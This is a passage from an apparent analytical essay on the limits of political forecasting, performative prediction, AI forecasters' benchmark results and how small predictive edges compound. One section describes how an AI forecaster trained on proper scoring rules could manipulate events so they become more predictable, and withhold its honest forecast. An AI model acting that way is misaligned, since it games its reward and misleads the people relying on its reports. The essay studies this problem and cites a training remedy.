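| 4th | 59.0% | 44.5% |
| 5th | 59.5% | 57.7% |

In the first election, the error halves each time and the forecasts approach 60%. In the second, the error grows by 40% each time and changes direction, until the forecasts swing between 0% and 100%. The method of correction causes these swings. A forecaster who moved only halfway towards each new result would get 52%, 49.6% and 50.1%, and so could still find the answer.

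These reactions are much stronger than those real polls are likely to cause. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues attribute the move towards leaders to mental shortcuts and the move towards underdogs to a sense of fairness. They note that researchers disagree about how strong both effects are.

### What the 1954 result leaves open

A forecaster can know that a correct forecast exists without knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. If voters in the first election reacted half as strongly, so that *v* = 0.3 + 0.25*f*, the correct forecast would be 40% instead of 60%, and the candidate would lose a two-way race.

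Sometimes no correct forecast exists. Suppose a country puts its army on alert whenever its intelligence service publishes an attack probability of 50% or higher, and its enemy attacks only if the army is not on alert. Any forecast below 50% leads to an attack, and any other forecast prevents one. A correct forecast would have to be 100% before an attack or 0% before peace, but publishing 100% prevents the attack and publishing 0% leads to one. The 1954 proof doesn't apply, because the outcome changes abruptly from attack to peace at 50%.

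Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, accepts the proof but argues that its assumptions often fail, so that self-defeating reactions make prediction impossible in some cases. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public forecast might not exist unless the forecaster used a very narrow class of data. The assumption of smooth change is fairly safe for millions of voters but much less safe for a cabinet of ten, where one minister changing their mind moves the vote by ten points.

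### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers have returned to the problem because companies now use predictive models to make decisions about people. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when someone repeatedly uses a model and retrains it on the resulting data. The paper calls a model performatively stable if retraining would leave it unchanged.

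They proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if:

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The constant γ measures how sharply the penalty for errors curves upward around the best forecast, and β limits how quickly the penalty's slope can change. If the penalty is the squared error, γ and β are equal in the election examples, so the condition is ε < 1. This means that people's reaction to a change in the forecast must be smaller than the change itself. The election where voters back the leader meets this condition, with ε = 0.5, but the other election, with ε = 1.4, does not. When the condition fails, retraining may never settle.

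Later work weakened these requirements. For example, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to a broad class of methods that learn from one case at a time and whose average error ends up close to that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. The paper concerns stability rather than accuracy.

Perdomo showed that a forecaster can always make calibrated forecasts by choosing at random among forecasts, even when outcomes jump as they do in the army example. In that example, an intelligence service could publish 49.9% half the time and 50.1% the other half. An attack would then follow half of its forecasts, so they would be right on average. But they would be useless to anyone who took them at face value, since both mean "about even". Perdomo proved that a forecast can pass very demanding tests of calibration and still explain none of the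 variation in outcomes.

These methods need many similar cases. In Perdomo's result, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so cutting the error to a tenth requires a hundred times as many cases. The theory also assumes that people react to the same model in the same way each time. A lender may see thousands of similar applicants a month, but a country has few revolutions, and each one changes how people respond to talk of another.

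*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further danger, which is that the people a forecaster studies may act as predicted while everyone else does the opposite. A party leader who tests a message only on loyal members could run into this problem. The paper also finds a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

### Accurate forecasts that do harm

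A forecaster who can influence events may score better by making them easier to predict. Suppose a trusted forecaster publishes a probability *f* that a government will fall this year. The higher *f* is, the more allies desert the government, so the actual chance that it falls becomes 0.1 + 0.8*f*.

| Published forecast | Actual chance of falling | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
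| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Only the 50% forecast is calibrated, and repeatedly correcting the forecast would lead to it, but it has the worst expected score. A forecaster who cared only about the Brier score would publish 0% or 100% and would have no reason to prefer saving the government to bringing it down. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that stable models can likewise have the worst expected score.

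An AI system trained to score well could have the same incentive. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* argues that such a system may score better by making outcomes more predictable, and so may not report what it expects to happen. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson describe a training method that removes the incentive to manipulate events by giving the system no credit for changing the outcome. In the example above, a system trained this way would give the honest forecast of 50%, but the forecast would still affect the government's chances.

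### Opponents who randomise

An opponent has a reason to make forecasts fail. In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. If one player chooses by tossing a fair coin, the other wins half the time on average, whatever method they use. Even a superintelligence that knew everything about its opponent's personality and past choices could do no better, unless it could also predict or see the toss.

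People are bad at making random choices. When asked to imitate coin flips, they tend to switch too often, because long runs of heads don't look random. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a machine that looked for patterns in people's choices to guess the next one. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53%, far more than luck would explain. Practice helps, but even experts' choices follow some patterns. The economists Mark Walker and John Wooders reported in 2001 that top tennis players varied the direction of their serves roughly as game theory recommends, but switched sides too often.

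A player who can't predict an opponent can still have a best strategy. Suppose an attacker can use a wide mountain pass or a narrow one, and the defender can guard only one. Getting through the wide pass is worth 3 to the attacker, getting through the narrow pass is worth 1, and meeting the defender is worth nothing. By choosing the wide pass at random a quarter of the time, the attacker gains 0.75 on average whichever pass the defender guards:

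- Defender guards the wide pass: 0.75 × 1 = 0.75
- Defender guards the narrow pass: 0.25 × 3 = 0.75

The defender can also hold any attacker to an average of 0.75 by guarding the wide pass three-quarters of the time. Neither side knows what the other will do, but both can work out how to play and what average result to expect.

A superhuman adviser could randomise perfectly while looking for patterns in its human opponents' choices. The opponents could protect themselves by flipping a coin, if they were willing to follow the result. Leaders rarely make important decisions that way, partly because they would have to defend a bad result to colleagues. Randomising also hides a choice only until somebody acts on it. Once an army starts moving towards one pass, a spy or a satellite may reveal which. Many political conflicts also differ from matching pennies because the two sides share some interests,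 such as avoiding a war that would ruin both, so a side can benefit from being predictable.

### Keeping the forecast secret

Acting on a forecast can change the outcome even if the forecast is kept secret. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and so charges a higher interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely, even if the customer never learns of the forecast. Likewise, a government that secretly expects an attack may move troops to the border, and its neighbour may see them and prepare for war.

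A secret forecast that nobody acts on has no effect on events, but it also has no value to a planner. A planner can avoid this problem by forecasting the result of each possible action. The bank would estimate how likely the customer is to default at each interest rate, and the government would estimate how its neighbour would respond if the troops moved and if they stayed. A strategist needs these conditional forecasts anyway. Reflexivity adds no obstacle if the planner knows how others will respond. It limits a planner most when opponents can infer the plan and counter it, or when their response depends on a threshold that nobody has seen them reach.

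### When belief helps a side win

Suppose the finance minister and the foreign minister are competing to lead their party, and every delegate wants to have backed the winner. The delegates will vote for whichever minister they expect to win. A forecast that either minister will win will come true if every delegate believes it, so the forecaster's main problem is being believed. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and shows that in a group of trackers, a public forecast can be correct even when no correct private forecast was possible.

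Reflexivity is useful to a planner, who may not need to predict the winner if a credible announcement can determine who wins. Coups and Kuran's revolutionary cascades similarly depend on expectations about what others will do.

People have a motive to fake such announcements. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* describes CSP Polling, which released supposed polls of several American elections in 2017 and continued after the news site FiveThirtyEight identified it as a fake. The case shows that false forecasts are easy to publish, but not that they changed any votes. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, may offer another way to spread misleading forecasts. The national security expert Matthew Wein, quoted in Blockworks' *Can prediction markets make it rain?*, warns that hostile governments could combine strategic bets with information campaigns.

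False beliefs can spread widely before they fail. Biggs describes the scheme Charles Ponzi ran in Boston in 1920, which paid early investors with later investors' money. Its intake roughly quadrupled each month, from 17 investors early in the year to about 20,000 in July. The payments made the promise of high returns look true, but the scheme had no real business behind it and collapsed within weeks of closing to new money.

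Whether a belief can sustain a political victory depends on what the victory requires. The finance minister needs only the delegates' votes, so their expectation of a win can be enough. Some enemies may surrender early to an army that everyone expects to win, but the army still has to defeat those who fight on, as Russia found in Ukraine.

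## How close are the best human and AI forecasters to the limit?

Chaos, accidents and reflexivity are reasons to expect a ceiling on political forecasting, but they don't show how high it is. Today's best forecasters could be just below it or far below it. One way to find out is to calculate how well anyone could predict an outcome from the available information. Another is to keep improving data and models until forecasts stop getting better.

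### What the present reveals about the future

Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, defines the ceiling with information theory. Each forecast gets a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to what actually happened. The penalty is 0 bits for 100%, 1 bit for 50%, 2 bits for 25%, and one more bit each time the probability halves. Any forecaster's average penalty then has two parts:

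average penalty = uncertainty left by the information + error in using the information

The present data leave some uncertainty about the outcome, which sets a minimum average penalty for any forecaster who has only those data. A forecaster who ignores the data and always gives the base rate will have a higher average penalty. The difference between the two penalties is the mutual information between the data and the outcome. No forecaster, however intelligent, can use the same data to improve on the base rate by more than this amount.

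The table applies this to Ana, Bram and Cleo, the hypothetical forecasters who predicted whether ten governments would fall. In this example, the real chance of falling was 60% for each of the five weaker governments and 20% for each of the five stronger ones.

| Forecaster | Uncertainty left by the information | Error in using it | Average penalty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.846 | 0.125 | 0.971 |
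| Bram | 0.846 | 0 | 0.846 |
| Cleo | 0.846 | 0.257 | 1.103 |

The mutual information here is 0.125 bits. Bram reads the evidence perfectly, and even so he removes only about an eighth of Ana's uncertainty.

Catt's ceiling always depends on what information the forecaster has, so a limit for people who read the news doesn't apply to a government that reads everyone's messages.

Calculating the mutual information separately for each horizon would show how quickly the future becomes unpredictable. The decline may not be steady. In seasonal data, for example, current values may be more informative about the same month next year than about the months in between. Where the mutual information is close to zero, even the most complex model can barely improve on the base rate.

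Estimating mutual information requires many comparable cases from a period when conditions stayed the same, and these are rare in politics. Kushwaha and colleagues made such an estimate for African conflicts and found that knowing a conflict's type barely helped to predict its size. This result limits only what can be learned from the type, so other information, such as a general's diary, might still improve the prediction.

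### When more data stop helping

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) looked for a ceiling on predictive accuracy by experiment. They tried to predict, before anyone had shared a link on Twitter, how many times people would share it. Their data was 852 million tweets from February 2015. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last. The table shows how much of the variance in sharing the models explained.

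| What the model knew | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| The content and its past success | Under 5% |
| Basic facts about the user, such as number of followers | About 20% |
| The user's past success as well | 42% |
| The same, for tweets with complete data | 48% |

A model that used only how often people had shared the user's earlier tweets did almost as well as one that used all the available data, including the content and the user's interests. Martin and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the remaining error is due to randomness.

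They then simulated a network of 7 million users, in which each person who received a message had some chance of passing it on, and ran every starting situation 1,000 times. If all messages were equally infectious, a forecaster who knew exactly who started a message and how infectious it was could explain 93% of the variance, but this limit fell to 60% if infectiousness varied by 15%. In one set of simulations, raising the error in estimating infectiousness from 20% to 30% also lowered the variance explained from 80% to below 60%.

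The simulation treats each decision to share as random, which builds in some limit on prediction. The plateau in the real data is also weaker evidence of a limit than it looks, because a new kind of data can end a plateau. For example, outbreaks of war in long-peaceful countries looked almost unpredictable until Mueller and Rauh added news coverage.

Martin and colleagues think the limits are probably even lower in other social systems, where data are harder to get, but that doesn't follow for every kind of question. The Canadian intelligence analysts explained 76% of the variation in their outcomes, because whether a government will survive six months is often much easier to predict than how many people will share a link. The limit therefore has to be estimated separately for each kind of political question, and for most of them the only evidence is how well the best forecasters do.

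### AI draws level with superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing test of forecasts about real events. Half of the test's questions come from data series, such as share prices and counts of conflict events. The other half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and more often require judgement about one-off events.

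The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for news, makes forecasts with several models and uses another model to combine them. It was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. A test for a difference in overall accuracy between the two gave a p-value of 0.41, which is too large to be evidence of a difference but doesn't prove that they are equal. The institute describes its findings as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

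Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Their usual accuracy depends heavily on teamwork and updating. The institute extrapolates statistically to estimate how they would do on newer questions, and admits that this gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is sound. The comparison shows that AI has probably matched what good forecasters did alone in one sitting, but a well-run team would be harder to match.

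Good Judgment also suspects that some systems just copy the market. ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price for each market question, and one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse on market questions than the price they had been shown. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of entries tested. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9.

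Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price, which both had seen. So the best AI system seems to add something beyond the price, as the best humans do. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no result seems to have appeared by early December.

### The Metaculus tournaments

The forecasting platform Metaculus uses more recent human forecasts. Each season it compares a team of its ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The table gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where 0 is a tie.

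| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professionals led the bots by 0.26 points, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). But when Wilson ranked everyone separately, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. The direction of the gap was also uncertain in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, where the 95% confidence interval ran from the bots trailing by 4.87 points to the bots leading by 2.37.

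These tests were on events that had not yet happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that most earlier claims that AI had caught up relied on questions whose answers were already known. A model may have picked up those answers in training or from a search.

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest in which people and bots compete on the same questions. The blogger Scott Alexander reported in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten) that humans came first and second in one Cup of about fifty questions, and an AI from the company Preseen came third. By 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, although he works with Preseen. A year earlier, he had doubted that AI could compete. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

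So AI is now about as good as the best people on short-range questions, but the evidence doesn't cover longer-range ones. Metaculus scored its spring bots on 297 questions that all resolved between January and May 2026, so nobody was forecasting more than a few months ahead. Many market questions are also nearly settled when forecasters see them. Dominus notes that half of those on ForecastBench have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for anyone to stand out.

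Few of these questions concern the stability of a political system. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) will help a little, since it puts forecasts from three AI companies beside those from the Metaculus community and experts on American democracy.

### When more capable models do worse

Yes-or-no questions can hide large mistakes about how much something will change. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had about 30 language models forecast a range of possible values instead of a single probability. The more capable models made worse long-range forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster and may then collapse.

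In one test, models forecast simulated epidemics from the first 60 steps, without being told what the numbers represented. The more capable models raised their highest estimates to follow the exponential growth, so they did worse than weaker models when the epidemics peaked and shrank. When the growth was linear, the more capable models did better, even though those series also crashed. Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal in real data on Covid-19, hyperinflation and American house prices before the 2008 crisis. In a forecast of Brazilian prices in the 1980s, one model's response included the possibility that a currency reform would stabilise them, but its forecast still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

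This error was reducible, because weaker models made better forecasts from the same numbers. Telling the models that the numbers were Covid-19 cases in a particular country made the capable ones better again, though naming the subject didn't help with hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues did not test political violence, but wars and protest movements can also grow explosively and then stop. A planner who wants to know how large a war might get shouldn't rely on a model's record with yes-or-no questions.

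### How much room is left?

The results so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, but they would look the same if AI were still improving and on its way to surpassing people. Bots went from 20 points behind the professionals to about one point behind in roughly a year, and then their score barely changed from spring to summer. Showing a plateau would take several more seasons in which better models did not score higher.

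De Neufville expects further gains, partly because some of the agents' faults look easy to fix. For instance, they sometimes can't read web pages that people can. In half an hour, the agents can already do research that would take him a week, such as finding Ethiopian election results in Amharic documents.

Human and AI forecasters can also perform equally well because they make the same mistakes. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year. AI has since solved one. Events given a 5% chance should sometimes happen, but Alexander reports that both groups have underestimated AI progress every year.

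Daniel Reeves argues that forecasters have little room left to improve. In a 2010 study he co-wrote, prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for American football and 6% for film revenues. If thousands of people betting money can hardly improve on a simple formula, the formula may already be close to the limit. Alexander, who describes the study in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, replies that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to even out the teams and keep games unpredictable. He calculates that markets beat a constant 50% forecast by about 0.04 Brier points in the sports data, compared with 0.13 for Metaculus professionals on mostly geopolitical questions.

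The percentages in the 2010 study also can't show how much room is left. They measure the typical error (root mean squared error), which includes luck that nobody could predict. For games between a winning and a losing team, a model that used only home advantage and the teams' win-loss records had a typical error of 13.5 points and the market had 13.0, a gain of about 4%. Suppose luck alone would give even a perfect forecaster an error of 12.9. Squared errors add up, so the share of the avoidable error that the market removed is:

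(13.5² − 13.0²) / (13.5² − 12.9²) = 84%

If luck accounts for an error of only 8 points, the share is 11%. The small gain would be the same whether the market was near its ceiling or far below it.

### Alexander's anchors

Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. To guess how far, he uses a scale on which random guessing scores −20, an average person 0, professional forecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He then supposes that the best possible AI will improve on the best humans by as much as some earlier advance did. The last column shows the average probability such an AI would give to an event that does happen, when a market dominated by strong forecasters gives it 50%.

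| Earlier advance | AI's maximum score | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| From simple models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| From ordinary superforecasters to Samotsvety, an elite team | 65 | 56% |
| From human to computer chess | 85 | 62% |

These average gains of 4 to 12 percentage points are larger than they sound. An AI that could sort even-odds questions into two equal groups with real chances of 64% and 36% would give the events that happened an average probability of 54% (0.64² + 0.36² = 0.54). To average 62%, it would have to sort them into groups of about 75% and 25%. Its Brier score on these questions would be 0.23 in the first case and 0.19 in the second, compared with the market's 0.25.

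None of the anchors measures irreducible uncertainty. The size of an earlier improvement can't show whether another one as large is possible. Chess is an especially doubtful guide because it has no hidden information or luck, so a player with enough computing power could in principle play perfectly, whereas perfect political forecasting may be impossible. The inputs are also rough. Alexander describes some of the scores as napkin maths done partly by AI, and Samotsvety's score comes from the team's own account of its record. He accepts that the true figure could be totally different.

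The dispute is therefore still open, but there is little evidence that people are close to the limit. On 57 market questions from the 2024 ForecastBench round, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 (lower is better), while market prices from ten days after the ones they had seen scored 0.100. The sample is small, but it suggests that forecasts could be more accurate than the market price on those questions. Nobody has comparable evidence for forecasts several years ahead, where there may be less room for improvement.

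### If we act, what happens?

All these results concern ordinary forecasts, not the conditional ones that planners need. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI models significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones about a year before his November 2026 article. Experts he spoke to thought AI had since improved but was still behind top superforecasters. The institute expects better measurements within months.

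Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a planner, because it may reflect correlation rather than causation. Suppose half of all ceasefires are fragile and half are solid, and the UN mostly sends peacekeepers to the fragile ones.

| | Fragile | Solid |
|---|---|---|
| Share that get peacekeepers | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of war with peacekeepers | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of war without them | 60% | 10% |

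Peacekeepers make war less likely in both groups. But a forecaster who can't tell the groups apart should give a 33% chance of war if peacekeepers go in and 20% if they don't. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a government that read them as advice would not send peacekeepers. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, describes this fault in a conditional forecast by the model Opus 5 and calls that forecast "worse than useless" for a decision-maker.

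One remedy is to ask for separate forecasts for fragile and solid ceasefires, and to do the same for any other factor that affects both the choice and the outcome. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. Alexander writes that at least one company tries something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works. The method would fail if the forecaster left out an important factor, such as a secret deal between the two armies.

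### Replaying history in Freeciv

In real politics, nobody can score forecasts of what would have happened under a different choice. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by using Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave language models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked about its state up to 210 turns later. To test causal forecasts, they copied the saved game, changed one thing in the copy and let it run. In one pilot they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they gave it 500 gold.

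All nine models in the main comparison showed a small positive average gain on both changes, which suggests they took the changes into account. Lee and colleagues call the pilots demonstrations and don't claim to have measured causal skill precisely.

The ordinary forecasts became less accurate further into the future, as political forecasts do. The average Brier score rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%. The models answered questions about the current turn almost perfectly, so they had not simply misread the reports. They were older than the systems that have since matched superforecasters, and newer ones may do better.

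A game like this could reveal the limit on forecasting accuracy. Lee and colleagues suggest restarting the same saved game many times with different random numbers. If a civilisation collapsed in 30 of 100 replays, the best possible forecast from that position would be about 30%, and no forecaster could expect a Brier score below 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7). Researchers could then estimate how much of a model's error was avoidable. A forecaster who reads only the report might face a lower limit on accuracy, because the report leaves out details contained in the saved game.

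None of this would establish the limit on predicting real politics. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another test that uses Freeciv, warns that good scores do not validate policy advice for human societies. The rival civilisations in Lee and colleagues' games follow fixed rules, so a model can do well without having to predict an opponent who is trying to outwit it.

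## Do small predictive edges add up to a decisive advantage?

An adviser only slightly better than its rivals at predicting the effects of each action might still be very valuable. A casino wins only a little more often than it loses, but it takes so many bets that it almost always ends the year in profit. A political planner would need similar conditions for a small edge to add up.

### Many small contests

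Suppose two parties compete in a series of equal, independent contests, and whoever wins most of them wins overall. If their forecasts are equally good, each party has a 50% chance of winning each contest. The table shows one party's chance of winning overall if better forecasts raise that figure to 52%, 55% or 60%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much an AI adviser would improve a planner's chances.

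| Number of contests | 52% in each | 55% in each | 60% in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 55% | 60% |
| 11 | 55% | 63% | 75% |
| 101 | 66% | 84% | 98% |
| 1,001 | 90% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With a 55% chance in each of 101 contests, the party wins 55.5 on average, about five more than half. Luck typically moves the total by about five in either direction (one standard deviation), so the party loses overall only when bad luck lowers its total by more than that, which happens about 16% of the time. Four times as many contests would quadruple the party's average lead but only double the typical effect of luck.

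Investors know this pattern as the fundamental law of active management, which Richard Grinold published in 1989:

information ratio ≈ information coefficient × √breadth

The information ratio is the average amount by which an investor beats a benchmark, such as a share index, divided by how much that amount typically varies. The information coefficient measures skill as the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. Breadth is the number of independent bets the investor makes in a year.

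An investor who is right on 55% of even-odds bets has a skill of 0.1 (0.55 − 0.45). With 100 bets a year, the information ratio is 0.1 × √100 = 1, and the investor beats the benchmark in about 84% of years. An investor who makes only four bets a year would have to be right 75% of the time (a skill of 0.5) to reach the same ratio.

The version taught by the CFA Institute, which trains investment professionals, also accounts for constraints that stop investors from acting fully on their forecasts. For example, a fund may expect a share price to fall but have a rule against betting on falling prices. Political planners face similar constraints, such as laws and coalition partners.

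### When a player can run out

Losing 45 of 101 contests does no harm if only the total counts. In many struggles, though, a player who loses too often early on is out. Mathematicians study this with a problem called gambler's ruin, in which two players hold 20 units between them and the loser of each round gives the winner one unit until somebody has all 20. A player who starts with *a* units and wins each round with probability *p* takes everything with a probability of:

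(1 − *r*^*a*) / (1 − *r*^20), where *r* = (1 − *p*)/*p*

If the odds are even, the formula doesn't apply, and the chance is simply the player's share of the units.

| Starting units | Even odds | 55% chance in each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19% |
| 5 | 25% | 65% |
| 10 | 50% | 88% |
| 15 | 75% | 97% |

The edge nearly quadruples the chance of winning for a player who starts with one unit, but that player still loses about four times out of five, usually within a few rounds. To have an even chance, the player would need to win two-thirds of the rounds. A player who starts with half the units is much more likely to survive long enough for the edge to matter.

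Bigger bets make the edge less useful. If two players with ten units each bet five at a time, the better player's chance of winning falls from 88% to 60%, and to 55% if they bet everything on one round. The weaker side in a political struggle may therefore prefer to settle everything at once, while the side with better advice should prefer a long series of small disputes.

*Fighting Battles, Winning Wars* (Smith, 1998) similarly models war as a random walk through many battles rather than a single lottery. Countries in the model often surrender once the war turns against them, before losing everything. Early surrender gives luck more influence. If both players in the ten-against-ten contest give up when they are down to five units, the better player wins 73% of the time instead of 88%.

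### How much to stake

Players who can choose their stakes have to balance average winnings against the risk of ruin. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, explains that betting everything every time gives the highest average winnings but makes eventual ruin almost certain, because a single loss takes all the player's money. Betting as little as possible minimises the risk of ruin but also the winnings.

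John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed a compromise in 1956. For bets that double or lose the stake, the Kelly rule is to stake this share of one's current money on each:

*f* = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

The Kelly criterion gives the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet with a 53% chance of winning, that stake is 6% of the player's money, and Thorp calculates that doubling the money takes about 385 bets. A player who regularly stakes more than about 12% will almost surely lose nearly everything in the end, despite the better odds.

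For a player who wins 55% of the time, the Kelly stake is 10%. The table shows what happens to 100 units after 100 bets. The typical result is the median, which comes from 55 wins and 45 losses.

| Share staked on each bet | Average result | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 165 | 146 |
| 10% | 270 | 165 |
| 20% | 724 | 99 |
| 40% | 5,050 | 1 |
| 100% | 1.4 million | 0 |

The high averages at the bottom of the table come from a few extremely lucky players. Almost everyone else who stakes that much is ruined, because a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain. A player who wins 40% and then loses 40% has only 84% of the starting money (1.4 × 0.6).

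Overconfidence also leads a player who follows the Kelly rule to bet too much. A player who wins 55% of the time but believes the figure is 60% will stake 20%, and will typically make no gain despite having a real edge. One who believes it is 65% will stake 30% and typically lose four-fifths of the money. Ziemba (2016) counts the extremely large bets that the rule can require among its bad properties. A player with a 95% chance of winning would stake 90%, which is dangerous for anyone whose certainties are as unreliable as those of the experts in Tetlock's first study.

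Even a perfectly calibrated player who follows the rule exactly has about a 50% chance of falling to half their initial money at some point. Staking half as much lowers that chance to about 12% and keeps three-quarters of the growth rate. Such caution matters more in politics than in gambling, since a leader who loses half their support may not stay in office long enough to recover.

People don't find the rule by instinct. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals, $25 each to bet on a simulated coin for half an hour. They told the participants that the coin would land heads 60% of the time, and capped winnings at $250. In simulations, betting a constant 10% to 20% of one's money on heads reached the cap about 95% of the time. Only 21% of the participants reached it, and 28% lost practically everything.

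The average stake was a sensible 15%, but participants kept switching between betting too little and betting too much. Eighteen of them bet all their money on a single flip, and two-thirds bet on tails at least once. Since they all knew the odds, better forecasts could not have helped them. An AI adviser could therefore have an advantage over human rivals just by acting more consistently on the same forecasts, if the leader it advises follows the advice.

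### Plans that need every step to work

Small edges add up much less when every step of a plan must succeed. Suppose a plan has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The whole plan has about a 3% chance of success (0.5^5). If better advice raises the chance at every step to 55%, the plan's chance rises to about 5% (0.55^5), which is an improvement of more than half, but the plan still fails about 95% of the time. For the plan to have an even chance of success, each step would need about an 87% chance.

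The steps in a real plan are rarely independent. For example, an army that is loyal to the government will probably obey every order it gets that week. Long plans are therefore more likely to succeed than the simple multiplication suggests. In one standard model with a correlation of 0.2 between steps, the plan's chance of success is 11% without the edge and 14% with it.

### Decisions that share the same mistake

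When the aim is to win most of a series of contests, correlation does harm. Suppose a party fights 100 local races using one theory about what voters want. If the theory is wrong, it will probably be wrong in most of those places at once, so good luck in one race won't make up for bad luck in another. If every pair of results has the same correlation ρ, then *n* decisions carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

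*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, 100 decisions are equivalent to 4.8 independent ones, and 1,000 decisions to 4.98. The equivalent number never reaches 5 (1/ρ), however many decisions the party makes. If the party has a 55% chance of winning each of 101 contests, its chance of winning most of them falls from 84% when the contests are independent to about 59% with this correlation, only slightly better than its chance of winning one.

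*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) found the same kind of limit when people combine estimates whose errors are related. Ten similar experts may tell a business no more than two or three independent ones would, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. A thousand copies of the same AI model would probably have this problem in an extreme form. The copies can divide up the research, but averaging their answers won't remove an error they all acquired in training.

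### Poker and prediction markets

Poker players make so many separate decisions that researchers can see an edge build up. In *Beyond Chance?*, Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015) analysed a year of online real-money games, in which more than 600,000 accounts played 77 million hands. They picked out the best and worst 1% of players with at least 1,000 hands in the first six months, then compared the two groups' winnings on randomly drawn hands from the next six months.

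| Hands drawn for each group | How often the formerly best players did worse |
|---|---|
| 10 | 47% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 4% |

These results closely fit the square-root rule. Each tenfold increase in the number of hands makes the gap in skill about three times as large relative to luck (√10 ≈ 3.2), so the gap is hard to notice in an evening's play but obvious after 10,000 hands. Potter van Loon and colleagues consider skill to outweigh chance once the better players are ahead 75% of the time, which took about 1,500 hands, or 19 to 25 hours of play at a single table.

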